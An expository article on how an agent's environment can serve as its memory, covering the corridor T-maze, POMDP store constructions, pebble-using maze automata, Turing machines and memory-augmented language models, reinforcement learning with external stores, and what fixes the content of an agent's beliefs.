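# The Environment as an Agent's Memory, and How Surroundings Fix What Its Beliefs and Desires Are About

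## Agents, histories and attitudes

External memory is a part of an agent's environment that keeps information about the agent's past and that the agent can later observe. A shopping list is external memory for the person who wrote it, and so are footprints for a walker who has to find the way back. A mark is one item of external memory, such as a peg, a trail or a line in a file. Engineers want to know how much remembering an agent can leave to its surroundings and how it learns to do so. Philosophers ask what an agent believes and wants when part of what guides its behavior is outside it, and whether its surroundings help to settle what its beliefs are about. The subject draws on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward), automata theory (the mathematics of machines that move between states) and the philosophy of mind. These fields sometimes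 use the same words with different meanings, and "state", "memory" and "belief" cause the most confusion.

### Agent and environment

An agent is something that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts in. *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of an online textbook on artificial intelligence at artint.info, applies the term "agent" to thermostats, teams of robots and whole societies. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ from its sensors and takes an action aₜ. In models that include a reward, the agent receives it with the observation. The agent boundary is the line that a modeller draws between agent and environment, and only observations and actions cross it. An event outside the boundary can therefore affect what the agent does only by changing its observations.

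The boundary between agent and environment need not follow the agent's skin or casing. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and a person's muscles and skeleton. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. For example, someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

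### Histories, policies and internal states

The history at step t is the sequence of observations and actions so far:

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A history hₜ ends with an observation because the agent observes before it acts. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, from the information available to it. The most general kind uses the whole history, and π(a | hₜ) is the probability it gives to action a after history hₜ. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so its probabilities have the form π(a | oₜ). Policies between these extremes use the last k observations. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) call k the context length and call the memoryless case, k = 1, "Markovian".

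A rule defined on whole histories is a description of behaviour and not yet a mechanism. As artint.info's *Agents and Environments* points out, an agent cannot consult its history directly, because at any moment it has only its current observation and what it has retained. The internal state, mₜ, is whatever inside the agent boundary carries information from one step to the next. An agent with an internal state needs two functions, one to update the state and one to choose the action:

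mₜ₊₁ = u(mₜ, oₜ) and π(a | mₜ, oₜ)

The same textbook gives the example of a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Its rule is to order four dozen rolls when fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. The program could store all 20 prices. A program that uses less memory stores only a running estimate of the average and adjusts it each day. That estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so one program may buy when the other does not. An internal state is a summary, and the designer chooses what it leaves out. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an agent's representation bounded when it has only finitely many internal states to represent all possible histories. Every physical agent is presumably bounded in this sense.

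### Partial observability

In a fully observable environment, the current observation contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so a memoryless policy can do as well as any other. This is often not true under partial observability, where the agent does not see the environment's state xₜ. Instead, it receives an observation oₜ with probability ω(oₜ | xₜ), and two different states may produce the same observation. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a POMDP by its states, observations, actions and rewards, and the probabilities that link them.

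*Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, gives a simple example. A cart shuttles between a loading place and an unloading place, and it has no sensor for its own load. In the middle of the track it gets the same observation whether it is full or empty, although it should drive to the unloading place when full and to the loading place when empty. The cart's past determines whether it is full, since a cart that last visited the loading place is full. The past matters under partial observability because the history hₜ can narrow down the hidden state xₜ further than the observation oₜ does alone.

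How much an agent loses by ignoring its past depends on the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Singh and others that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses history.

### The corridor robot

A robot starts in front of a lamp that is red or green with equal probability. It drives forward through a corridor of L identical cells, without turning back, and comes to a junction. There it must turn left if the lamp was red and right if it was green. The lamp is out of sight by then, and the junction looks the same whichever color the lamp was. The robot has four possible observations: red, green, corridor and junction.

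This is a simplified T-maze, a memory test that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) traces to Bakker (2001). *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) uses the same four observations in its T-maze, but with "up" and "down" in place of the two colours.

Suppose first that the robot has a memoryless policy. At the junction it has one observation to go on, so it turns left with some fixed probability p, whatever the lamp was. Its chance of success is

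½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

The robot's chance of success does not depend on p. A robot that always turns left succeeds half the time, and so does one that tosses a coin. In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give matching figures for their version of the maze, where the best policy has an expected return of 1.0 and the best Markovian policy has 0.5. Peshkin and colleagues note, however, that in some problems random memoryless policies do significantly better than deterministic ones.

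Memory helps the robot only if it goes all the way back to the lamp. With L = 10, the robot makes twelve observations: the lamp, ten cells and the junction. A policy that uses all twelve can succeed every time, but one that uses only the last eleven does no better than a memoryless policy. Ni and colleagues used this property to measure how far back neural networks could remember, and found that Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, could handle a gap of 1,500 steps.

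Now give the robot one bit of internal state. The bit starts at 0. The update function u sets it to 1 when the robot observes red, and otherwise leaves it alone. At the junction the robot turns left if the bit is 1 and right if it is 0. It then succeeds in both cases:

½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1

The memory a robot needs now depends on the number of colours rather than the length of the corridor. With R equally likely colours and an exit for each, a memoryless robot succeeds on average once in R attempts, while a robot with log₂ R bits of memory succeeds every time. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) checked this bit count on networks that learned to copy an expert in such a maze. In every training run that passed the study's test of sufficiency, the network carried at least log₂ R bits down the corridor and none past the junction. With four possible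 cues, the successful networks carried exactly 2.00 bits. With two, they carried between 1.00 and 1.50 bits, so some kept a little more than the one bit the task required.

Finally, take the bit away and put a peg beside the lamp. The robot can raise the peg as it sets off, and the peg is tall enough to be visible from the junction. The junction now looks different in the two cases, and the following memoryless policy is enough:

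- on red, raise the peg and drive on;
- on green, leave the peg down and drive on;
- at the junction with the peg up, turn left;
- at the junction with the peg down, turn right.

The robot again succeeds with certainty. Its policy is formally memoryless, because each action depends only on the current observation. Yet its turn at the junction depends on a lamp it saw L + 1 steps earlier, because the peg now stores the one bit that the internal state stored before.

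The one-half result therefore holds only if nothing the robot does at the start leaves a trace that it can observe at the junction. In a wider corridor, a robot that could sense which wall it was near could keep to the left wall after red and the right wall after green. Its position would then record the cue, so it would need neither bit nor peg. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) is designed to prevent this. The player cannot act on the cue for a set number of steps, after which the program moves it to the centre of the maze.

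### Attitudes and their content

An attitude is a belief, a desire or a similar state that is about something. Its content is what it is about, meaning the condition under which a belief is true or a desire is satisfied. Suppose the robot stands at the junction with its bit at 1 and turns left. An onlooker explains the turn by saying that the robot believes the lamp was red and wants to end up in the arm that matches the lamp. The belief is true if the lamp was red and false if it was green. The desire is satisfied if the robot ends up in the matching arm. Attitudes of different kinds can share a content, as when one person believes that a door is shut and another wants it to be shut.

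A state that has content can be wrong. Suppose the lamp was green and an electrical fault flips the bit from 0 to 1 halfway down the corridor. The robot then turns left into the wrong arm. On the onlooker's account, it acted on a false belief and its desire went unsatisfied. A purely electrical account would include the fault and the turn but no false belief, because a voltage is neither true nor false.

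Computer scientists often use "belief" more loosely. The textbook at artint.info defines an agent's belief state as all the information the agent has remembered, which can include goals and intentions as well as facts. The belief state can also be just a program counter, which records the agent's place in a fixed list of instructions. The textbook calls this "a very general notion of belief". The neutral term for whatever an agent retains is "internal state", and showing that an internal state is a belief with content requires further argument.

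### Storage, content and the choice of model

We need different kinds of evidence to determine where the robot stores its information, what its states are about, and which model of it is right.

An experimenter can determine where the information is by lowering the peg while the robot is halfway down the corridor after detecting a red lamp. If the robot then turns right, the peg held the record the robot used. The same test works on the bit. Neither test requires a position on what the peg or the bit means, or on the extended mind thesis, the view that things outside the body can be part of an agent's mind.

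It is harder to test what a state is about. Flipping the bit shows that it controls which way the robot turns, but not whether a 1 means "the lamp was red", "left is the correct way", or nothing at all. In this corridor the first two readings always agree, but they would conflict in a building where a red lamp signalled a right turn. According to content externalism, what an attitude is about depends partly on things outside the agent, so inspecting the robot's circuits could not settle the question even in principle.

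A modeller must first decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. The design of Peshkin and colleagues consists of a set of memory bits and a learner that reads and sets them. A modeller can treat the learner alone as the agent, which then has a memoryless policy and an external memory, or treat the same learner and bits together as an agent with an internal state. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that this choice matters for theory, because moving a processing step from the agent to the environment changes the optimal value functions (the expected future reward under the best behaviour) even though the problem is the same.

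Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that even whether a system is an agent depends on prior commitments about its boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and what counts as adapting. Their point about goals is strong, because behaviour alone does not fix what a system wants. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees", and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. One principle that they consider for choosing among descriptions is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful. The textbook at artint.info makes a similar point about dogs. A model of drug detection may need to treat the dog as having goals, while another model can treat it as part of the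 environment.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, and they argue for this philosophically, without a formal proof. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the corridor robot. A modeller may count the peg as part of the agent or the environment, and either model predicts a correct turn every time. A model that leaves out the peg predicts a correct turn half the time, and a few dozen runs would refute it.

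## How a mark in the world replaces an internal state

The corridor robot did equally well with one bit of internal memory or a peg in its environment. More generally, if an agent has finitely many internal states, a designer can move them into the environment and leave the agent with a memoryless policy that behaves exactly the same way.

### The enlarged decision problem

The construction starts with a POMDP that has hidden states x, observations o and actions a, and an agent whose internal state takes values in a finite set M. It then proceeds in three steps.

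1. Add a store to the environment. At each step the store is in one state m from M, and it starts in the state in which the agent's internal state would have started.
2. Let every action include a write. The agent now chooses a pair (a, w). The part a acts on the original environment as before, and w becomes the next state of the store, so mₜ₊₁ = w. To leave the store unchanged, the agent writes back the value it finds there.
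3. Let every observation include a reading. The agent now observes the pair (oₜ, mₜ).

The rewards do not change. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a more general version, in which writing to the store may have a random result, and prove that the enlarged problem is still a POMDP.

The original agent updated its internal state by u(m, o) and chose actions by π(a | m, o). On the enlarged problem, the following memoryless policy takes its place:

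π′(a, w | o, m) = π(a | m, o) if w = u(m, o), and 0 otherwise

Each sequence of observations, actions and rewards has the same probability for both agents. To show this, suppose the store matches the internal state at step t. Both agents then choose each action with the same probability, and the environment responds with the same probabilities. The store and the internal state both update to u(mₜ, oₜ), so they also match at the next step. Since they match at the first step, they match at every step.

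For the corridor robot, M is {0, 1}. The robot follows the same rule as before, except that it now rewrites its record at every step. On (corridor, 1), for example, it drives on and writes 1 again. Its whole policy is a table of eight rows, one for each combination of the four observations and two store states.

The converse does not always hold when a controller updates its memory by u(m, o), which depends only on the current memory m and the observation o. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, prove that controllers with k memory states on the original problem produce exactly the same behaviour as memoryless policies on the enlarged one, but their controllers may also use the chosen action a to update memory. This makes no difference if the agent never randomises, because m and o then determine the action. Suppose,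 however, that a robot tosses a coin at a fork and later has to know which way it went. On the enlarged problem it can choose "left, write 1" half the time and "right, write 0" the other half, so the store records the toss. A controller that updates by u(m, o) sets its bit the same way whichever branch it takes. The equivalence holds in both directions if the update can also depend on a and can itself be random.

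Writing can also take extra time. The construction lets the agent act and write in the same step, but this multiplies the number of available actions by 2ᵏ for a store of k bits, or by 1,024 for ten bits. Peshkin and colleagues mostly prefer to add separate actions that change one bit each. This keeps the list of actions short, but the agent loses at least one step whenever it changes the store. The corridor robot would have to stop at the lamp to raise its peg.

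### How many histories a store can separate

A store of k bits has 2ᵏ states. If the agent writes to the store by a fixed, deterministic rule, and the store changes only as that rule specifies, each history leaves the store in one definite state, so the store sorts histories into at most 2ᵏ classes. The agent can't distinguish two histories that end in the same observation and the same store state, and it will treat them alike as long as later observations are the same.

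A task that requires n different actions after histories ending in the same observation needs at least log₂ n bits of memory. The log₂ R bits needed for R lamp colours are one case of this limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a recall task in which every situation produces the same observation and the agent earns a reward only by performing three different actions in a set order. The agent has to tell three situations apart, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so one bit is too few and two are enough.

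There is also a size that always suffices, provided a certain count is finite. A history matters for future reward only through the probabilities it gives to the hidden states. (The POMDP literature calls this distribution a "belief state", a third technical use of the word "belief".) A store is large enough if some writing rule keeps apart any two histories that end in the same observation but give different distributions. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the following number of bits is enough:

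⌈log₂ |O|⌉ + ⌈log₂ |A|⌉ + ⌈log₂ B⌉

Here |O| and |A| are the numbers of observations and actions, B is the largest number of distinct distributions that can go with a single observation, and the brackets mean rounding up. The bits store the last observation, the last action and the last distribution, which together with the new observation determine the new distribution. In a corridor of ten cells, the robot has four observations (2 bits) and three actions (2 bits). The observation "corridor" can go with 20 distributions, one for each cell and lamp colour (5 bits). The formula gives nine bits, but the task needs only one. Most of the extra bits track the robot's cell, which is irrelevant to the turn.

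In some problems B is infinite. As Junges and colleagues note, the best possible chance of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states may then require infinite memory. Finite memory can often approximate the optimum, however. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) proves that, when the aim is to maximize long-run average reward, for any ε > 0 some finite-memory policy comes within ε of the optimum. By the construction above, a memoryless agent with a finite store of marks can come equally close.

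### What the store has to provide

The proof of equivalence assumed a store that works perfectly. Physical marks only partly meet the proof's four assumptions, each of which can fail independently.

The mark an agent leaves must still be there when the agent needs it, but it doesn't have to last forever. The peg, for example, has to stand for L + 1 steps and can fall over once the robot has turned.

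The mark also has to be visible when the agent needs it. In the enlarged problem, every observation contains a reading, but the corridor robot needs only the one at the junction. A peg that stays in place but is too short to see from the junction doesn't help the robot.

The agent has to find the right item, which is trivial with one peg but may be hard with many. Suppose the corridor has a row of 100 pegs and the robot uses a different one on each journey. If neither a label nor a fixed order identifies today's peg, the robot must remember which one it used. That takes up to seven bits, which is more memory than it would need to remember the colour of the lamp.

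Finally, nothing else may change the store. The equation mₜ₊₁ = w does not account for changes made by wind, a cleaner or a second robot. If two robots share a peg, its position depends on whichever of them last moved it.

Martin and colleagues take three tests for external memory from earlier philosophical work, including an argument that slime mould trails qualify. The tests require a memory to be useful for decisions and open to change, and some process to select what is relevant. In experiments by Martin and colleagues, agents also benefited from fixed paths that they could read but not alter, and the researchers suggest that the tests may need refinement. I think a better response is to call a fixed path a signpost rather than a memory, because it carries no information about what the agent itself did.

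### A peg that sometimes flips

Suppose now that the peg changes position with probability q while the robot is in the corridor. A raised peg may fall, and a lowered one may spring up. Because the general construction allows a random response to a write, this peg still fits the enlarged problem. A robot that trusts the peg succeeds whenever it has not flipped:

½ · (1 − q) + ½ · (1 − q) = 1 − q

With q = 0.1 the robot succeeds in 90% of runs. With q = ½ the peg is useless, and above ½ the robot should do the opposite of what the peg indicates. Hiding the peg lowers the success rate less than flipping it does. If fog hides the peg in a fraction v of runs and the robot then guesses, it succeeds with probability 1 − v/2, so fog in one run out of ten lowers the success rate by five percentage points, while flipping the peg that often lowers it by ten.

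An internal bit that is wrong with probability q at the junction gives the same 1 − q. What matters is how the errors arise. Suppose an electrical fault flips the bit with probability ε at each of the L + 1 steps, independently. The bit is wrong at the junction if it has flipped an odd number of times, which has probability

½ · [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴸ⁺¹]

With ε = 0.01 and ten cells, the bit is wrong with probability of about 0.10, so it is as reliable as the peg with q = 0.1. With 100 cells, a robot relying on the bit succeeds only 56% of the time. A peg that can fail only when it is raised or lowered still gives 90% success, however long the corridor is. If the corridor were windy and the robot well shielded, the bit would be more reliable than the peg.

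Keeping both the bit and the peg makes the robot no more successful than keeping only the more reliable one, because when they disagree it can do no better than follow that one. Three pegs are better than one if the robot follows the majority. When each peg flips independently with probability 0.1, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of runs, compared with 10% for a single peg. The gain disappears if the pegs fail together, as when one gust knocks over all three.

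Noise also limits where a theorem by Martin and colleagues applies. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a particular, different observation came earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page, so seeing the folded page guarantees that she once saw it unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation. A peg with q = 0.01 doesn't meet the definition because it guarantees no earlier observation, although it raises the robot's success from 50% to 99%. Martin and colleagues leave the case of partial information open.

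### Pebbles in a maze

In the corridor, a mark did only what an extra bit of internal state would have done. Marks do more for a machine that has a fixed number of internal states but whose surroundings may be of any size. Mathematicians have studied this case with mazes.

A maze here is a finite connected region of a square grid. The searcher is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It can tell north from south and east from west, senses which neighbouring cells are free, and moves one cell at a time. To search the maze, it must visit every free cell. A pebble is a marker that the automaton can carry, put down, detect when it is in the same cell, and pick up again.

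According to *Graph Exploration* (2024), Claude Shannon began the field with an automaton that could explore any maze on a 5 × 5 grid. Lothar Budach proved in 1975 that no finite automaton can search all finite plane labyrinths, as *One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths* (Hoffmann, 1981) words the result. Every automaton therefore fails to search some maze, although for any given maze one can build an automaton with enough states to store a route through it.

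*Exploring Wedges of an Oriented Grid by an Automaton with Pebbles* (2023) gives a simpler proof, for an infinite wedge of open grid, that shows the basic difficulty. An automaton with s states that crosses open ground must repeat a state within s steps. Since all the cells there look alike, it then repeats the same moves, each round shifted by the same distance in the same direction. Its path stays between two parallel lines, so it never reaches the cells beyond them. Budach's theorem is harder to prove because walls can interrupt such a cycle, so the maze has to be designed for the particular automaton it traps.

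Pebbles remove the limitation. According to *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (2018), Shah showed that five pebbles are enough, Blum and Sakoda reduced the number to four, and Blum and Kozen reduced it to two in 1978. Hoffmann proved that one is not enough, so two is the minimum.

Blum and Kozen's method, which LaValle explains in *Algorithms for maze searching*, starts from an automaton with a counter, a device that stores one number of any size. The automaton follows walls, so it could circle one obstacle forever and miss the rest. The counter holds its latitude, or how far north it is of its starting point, which lets it identify the westernmost of each obstacle's southernmost corners. It then behaves as if a thin wall ran south from each of these corners. These imaginary walls join all the obstacles to the outer boundary, so that wall-following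 becomes a single closed tour, and zigzags along the way cover the open cells.

The automaton must also detect whether it has gone round a loop clockwise or anticlockwise. The number of right turns minus the number of left turns is 4 for a clockwise loop and −4 for an anticlockwise one. These numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 3, so three internal states are enough to keep track of the turns. Latitude can't be tracked with a fixed number of states in this way, because its range grows with the maze.

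The automaton can replace the counter with two pebbles by storing the number as the distance between them and adjusting that distance as it moves along a boundary. *Tile Reconfiguration by a Finite Automaton* (2025) reports that searching a maze of n cells takes on the order of n² steps with a counter of about log n bits, and on the order of n³ steps with pebbles. Pebbles are slower because the automaton has to walk to them to read or change the number.

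Two pegs that can only be up or down store two bits. Two distinguishable pebbles in a maze of a million cells have about a million million possible arrangements, enough to store nearly 40 bits. The automaton's own position also depends on its past, but without pebbles it cannot tell its position from its surroundings, so it cannot use that position as memory.

The result depends on the regular layout of mazes. General graphs are networks of points and links without compass directions. *Automata with Nested Pebbles Capture First-Order Logic with Transitive Closure* reports that no finite automaton with a fixed number of pebbles can search all of them, even if they are limited to graphs that can be drawn flat without crossing links. According to *Graph Exploration*, a robot with a single pebble can explore any undirected graph, but it cannot be a finite automaton because its internal memory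 has to grow with the graph.

### A finite control with a tape outside it

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has the same division between a fixed machine and marks outside it. Its finite control has a fixed number of internal states. Its tape is a row of squares, as long as the computation requires, with one symbol on each. At every step the control reads the symbol on the current square, writes a symbol there, moves one square left or right, and enters its next internal state. Here the control is the agent, the tape is its external memory, and the symbol it reads is its observation.

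A machine that can write on its tape needs only a few internal states to check whether a string of any length consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It crosses off one a and one b on each pass until none are left or one kind runs out. A finite automaton that reads the string once from left to right cannot do this for strings of every length. It has finitely many states, so two different numbers of a's, say i and j, must leave it in the same state. If it correctly accepts i a's followed by i b's, it will also wrongly accept j a's followed by i b's.

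But the control cannot give up its internal state entirely, because once it moves to the next square, it can no longer read the symbol it just wrote. To do without internal state, the construction at the start of this section would need another store, such as a small register that moves with the control and that it can always read.

Dale Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced the finite control of a Turing machine with a language model. A model that answers deterministically and reads only a limited length of text has finitely many possible inputs, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton, whatever its size. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that stores strings under names. A simple outer program fetched prompts from the memory, passed them to the model and stored the model's answers in the memory. Without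 any change to the model's weights, the combination simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which can carry out any computation given a suitable description.

The proof assumes that the memory has no size limit and that the model answers every prompt in the simulation correctly, with no randomness. The outer program is limited to simple text matching so that it cannot do the computing itself. A table with 30 rows, one for each pair of state and symbol, could then serve as the control in place of the model. Reliability is the harder requirement, because a control that averages one error per million steps has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a million-step computation.

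Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without a separate memory. The model reads a long text through a window that moves forward and adds its output to the end of the same text, so the text beyond the window serves as its external memory. They showed that 2,027 rewriting rules are enough for the simulation, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a single fixed prompt, applied every rule correctly. Unlike a Turing machine, the model cannot go back to an earlier mark, and it rereads its marks only in the order it wrote them.

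## Learning to use the world as memory

A designer wrote the corridor robot's two rules for when to raise the peg and which way to turn on seeing it. An agent that learns by trial and error starts with neither rule. It adjusts its policy based on the rewards it receives, and the reward for making a good mark comes only later, if the agent also reads the mark correctly.

### Bits that an agent can set and clear

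In 1999, Peshkin and colleagues gave a learning agent one external bit and two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. Every observation included the bit. The agent earned rewards only for completing the task, not for using the bit.

They compared two learning algorithms. The first, SARSA(λ), keeps a table of estimates Q(x, a), one for each observation x and action a, of the reward that will follow. In the simplest version, SARSA(0), the agent corrects one estimate after each step:

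Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γQ(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and x′ and a′ are the next observation and action. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In SARSA(1), at the other extreme, the agent waits until the trial ends and moves every estimate towards the reward that actually followed.

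This difference affects whether an agent can learn to use marks. Suppose the corridor robot can see its peg only at the junction. Under SARSA(0), the estimates for raising the peg and for leaving it down both move towards the value of being in the corridor, which looks the same either way, so the robot never learns to prefer one. Under SARSA(1), both estimates move towards what happened at the junction, so the robot can learn the difference. Peshkin and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best on their harder tasks.

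The second algorithm, VAPS (value and policy search), came from Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore. It blends SARSA-style estimates with a direct search for policies that earn more, in proportions set by a parameter β. Peshkin and colleagues had to set β to 1 or very close to it, which makes the method almost pure policy search. With a table of estimates and a reward only at the end, the method comes down to counting. For each trial, action u after observation x receives credit or blame in proportion to

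N(x, u) − N(x) · Pr(u | x)

where N(x) is the number of times x occurred and N(x, u) the number of times the agent responded with u. The difference measures how far the agent departed from its usual behaviour. Suppose x occurs once. If the agent takes an action that had a probability of 0.05, that action gets a weight of 0.95. If it takes one that had a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.05. A bad outcome therefore counts 19 times as heavily against the rare action.

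One of the five tasks was a small test problem from Baird and Moore that needs no memory, and another was a maze with 11 states and only six different observations. The other three were versions of the cart that cannot sense its own load. The first version had three locations and the second had five. The third had two loading places and a penalty for loading at the wrong one.

Both algorithms solved the first three tasks easily. On the five-location track, Peshkin and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times for 1,000 trials. Most runs settled at the optimal length of nine steps, which fits eight moves there and back plus one step to change the bit. A few reached nine steps and then got worse. With two loading places, VAPS consistently came close to the optimum and SARSA(1) did not. Even a cart with a good policy sometimes picks up the wrong load while exploring. SARSA(1) then lowers its estimates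 for every choice in that trial, including the correct ones, while VAPS applies most of the penalty to the unusual choice.

### Stores that hold only true records

These results did not carry over to larger problems, and Toro Icarte and colleagues report that little work followed. In 2016, Zhang and others tried memories made of continuous numbers, but they had to train their agents by imitation because the agents did not learn to control the memory from reward alone.

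Toro Icarte and colleagues traced the difficulty of learning to use memory to the type of memory provided. One of their tests was a small grid with a cookie and a button. Until the agent presses the button, a hidden force turns 90% of its upward moves into downward ones. The agent cannot see whether the force is on, so it has to remember whether it has pressed the button, which takes one bit. Yet neither of two standard learning algorithms could consistently solve the task when the agent had one bit of memory it could write to freely.

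One difficulty with free bits is that the number of possible writes doubles with every bit added. The other is that the agent can record events that haven't happened. An agent that writes "force off" before it reaches the button changes its observation from one that usually leads to little reward into one that usually leads to a lot. Its reward estimates then reinforce writing the false record.

The researchers compared four kinds of external store, each of size k:

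| Store | What it holds | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bk | k bits | the value of every bit at every step |
| Kk | the last k observations | nothing |
| Ok | k observations | whether to add the current observation |
| OAk | k observations, each with the action that followed | whether to add the current pair |

An O1 store holds one observation, and the agent chooses when to save a new one over it. The corridor robot could save its observation of the lamp and then save nothing else. It could fail to save that observation, or overwrite it with one of the corridor, but it could not see a green lamp and save an observation of a red one. In the cookie task, agents with O1 did better than both agents with one free bit and agents that automatically kept the previous observation.

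True records can still mislead an agent that learns one step at a time. In the recall task described earlier, the agent earns a reward of 1 for performing actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. With an OA1 store, it can perform and save 1, perform and save 2, and then perform 3. An agent that begins with action 2 and saves it has the same record as one that has performed 1 and 2, although it can no longer earn the reward. A one-step method gives both situations the same value, so it values beginning with action 2 at γ and beginning with action 1 at γ². With γ = 0.95, these values are 0.95 and about 0.90, so the agent switches to the sequence that earns nothing. In the experiment, Q-learning, a one-step method closely related to SARSA(0), switched back and forth between a perfect policy and a worthless one. Two free bits allowed more of these false shortcuts than OA1 did, and learning was less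 stable.

Basing each correction on more steps helped. In the cookie task, an algorithm that looked 20 steps ahead did far better than the same algorithm looking five steps ahead. A larger store also helped, because two different pasts are less likely to leave the same record when the record is longer.

For harder tests the researchers used PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, and ran each combination 30 times. They also trained agents with an LSTM, a neural network that carries an internal state from step to step. In two tasks with three rooms joined by a hallway, where the agent saw long runs of identical observations, the LSTM agents did no better than agents acting at random, while agents with O6 and OA6 stores solved both tasks. In two grid tasks designed to test memory, agents with O3 and OA3 stores learned good policies in every run, while about half of the LSTM runs ended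 in poor ones. The advantage was smaller in Atari games, where a single frame shows nearly everything that matters. In Pong, O3 was only about as good as an automatic record of the last three frames. On ordinary processors, training with Ok stores was 1.06 to 9.85 times as fast as training the LSTM.

These results support the diagnosis, but they do not show that external memory is better than internal memory in general. A designer could build the Ok store's useful restriction into an internal memory too.

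### Learning to write and read together

Even with a suitable store, an agent has to learn two things that are useful only in combination. The corridor robot makes this exact. Let w be the probability that it raises the peg on red minus the probability that it raises it on green. Let d be the probability that it turns left when the peg is up minus the probability that it turns left when the peg is down. Its chance of success is

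½ + ½ · w · d

A robot that writes perfectly but ignores the peg at the junction has w = 1 and d = 0, and succeeds half the time. A robot that is ready to read the peg but raises it at random also succeeds half the time. A beginner that acts at random has w = d = 0, and changing either one alone doesn't change its success rate. If by luck both reach 0.1, the robot succeeds in 50.5% of runs, and it would take about 40,000 runs to distinguish that from chance at two standard errors. Learning speeds up later because improving either factor increases the gain from improving the other.

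Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a learner can get stuck permanently. In their example, the agent takes two actions in a row, each chosen from four options numbered 0 to 3. The best sequence, 0 then 2, earns 1. Action 2 is a bad second choice after any other first action, and after two of them it earns −5. The agent acts and writes at random at the beginning, so its marks carry no information about its first action. Across all first actions, finishing with 2 earns an average of −2.375, while finishing with 3 earns about 0.56. The agent therefore gradually learns to finish with 3, and the best first action is then 1, for a total of 0.75. Once the agent has stopped finishing with 2, it gains nothing by recording whether it began with 0.

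The proof covers a store with any number of free bits and a learner that knows the exact value of every action under its current policy but improves that policy only in small steps. It also assumes a fixed rule for choosing between equally good writes. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant can make the shortfall arbitrarily large. In a simulation, a store of five free bits failed in the same way, while an OA1 store succeeded because its records are informative before the agent has learned anything. But in another small task, the same learner settled on a worse policy even though OA1 could represent the best one.

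Writing also changes the conditions under which an agent learns. *Memory-R2* (2026), on language-model agents, describes how memory makes an agent's past actions part of its future environment. This is a problem for training methods that run an agent several times and reward the runs that did better than the rest. Once the runs have written different things, their later parts start from different situations, so the comparison is unfair. Replacing an old record can also be harder than keeping it. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) found that transformer-based agents often failed at anything beyond simple retention, and that agents with structured memories succeeded only under narrow conditions. A corridor robot making a second journey must also replace a record, by lowering the peg it raised on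 the first.

### Reward and the organised workspace

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from such difficulties that reward maximisation alone cannot account for this behaviour. They borrow the cognitive scientist David Kirsh's idea of actions that organise a workspace, such as laying out tools or writing notes. These actions matter when the current observation lacks information relevant to the future. The agent then has to construct a better situation to act from, as well as choose well in its current one.

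Harutyunyan and colleagues distinguish whether an action leads to more reward from whether maximising reward is the principle behind it. They accept that the result "may (and should) be reward maximizing", but their claim is about the principle. Writing a note brings no direct reward, and the standard one-step equations treat the missing information as noise, which hides the benefit. An agent might therefore discover note-taking by luck, but not reliably. They add that practical systems already use extra training objectives to shape what an agent represents, which suggests that reward alone is too weak a guide.

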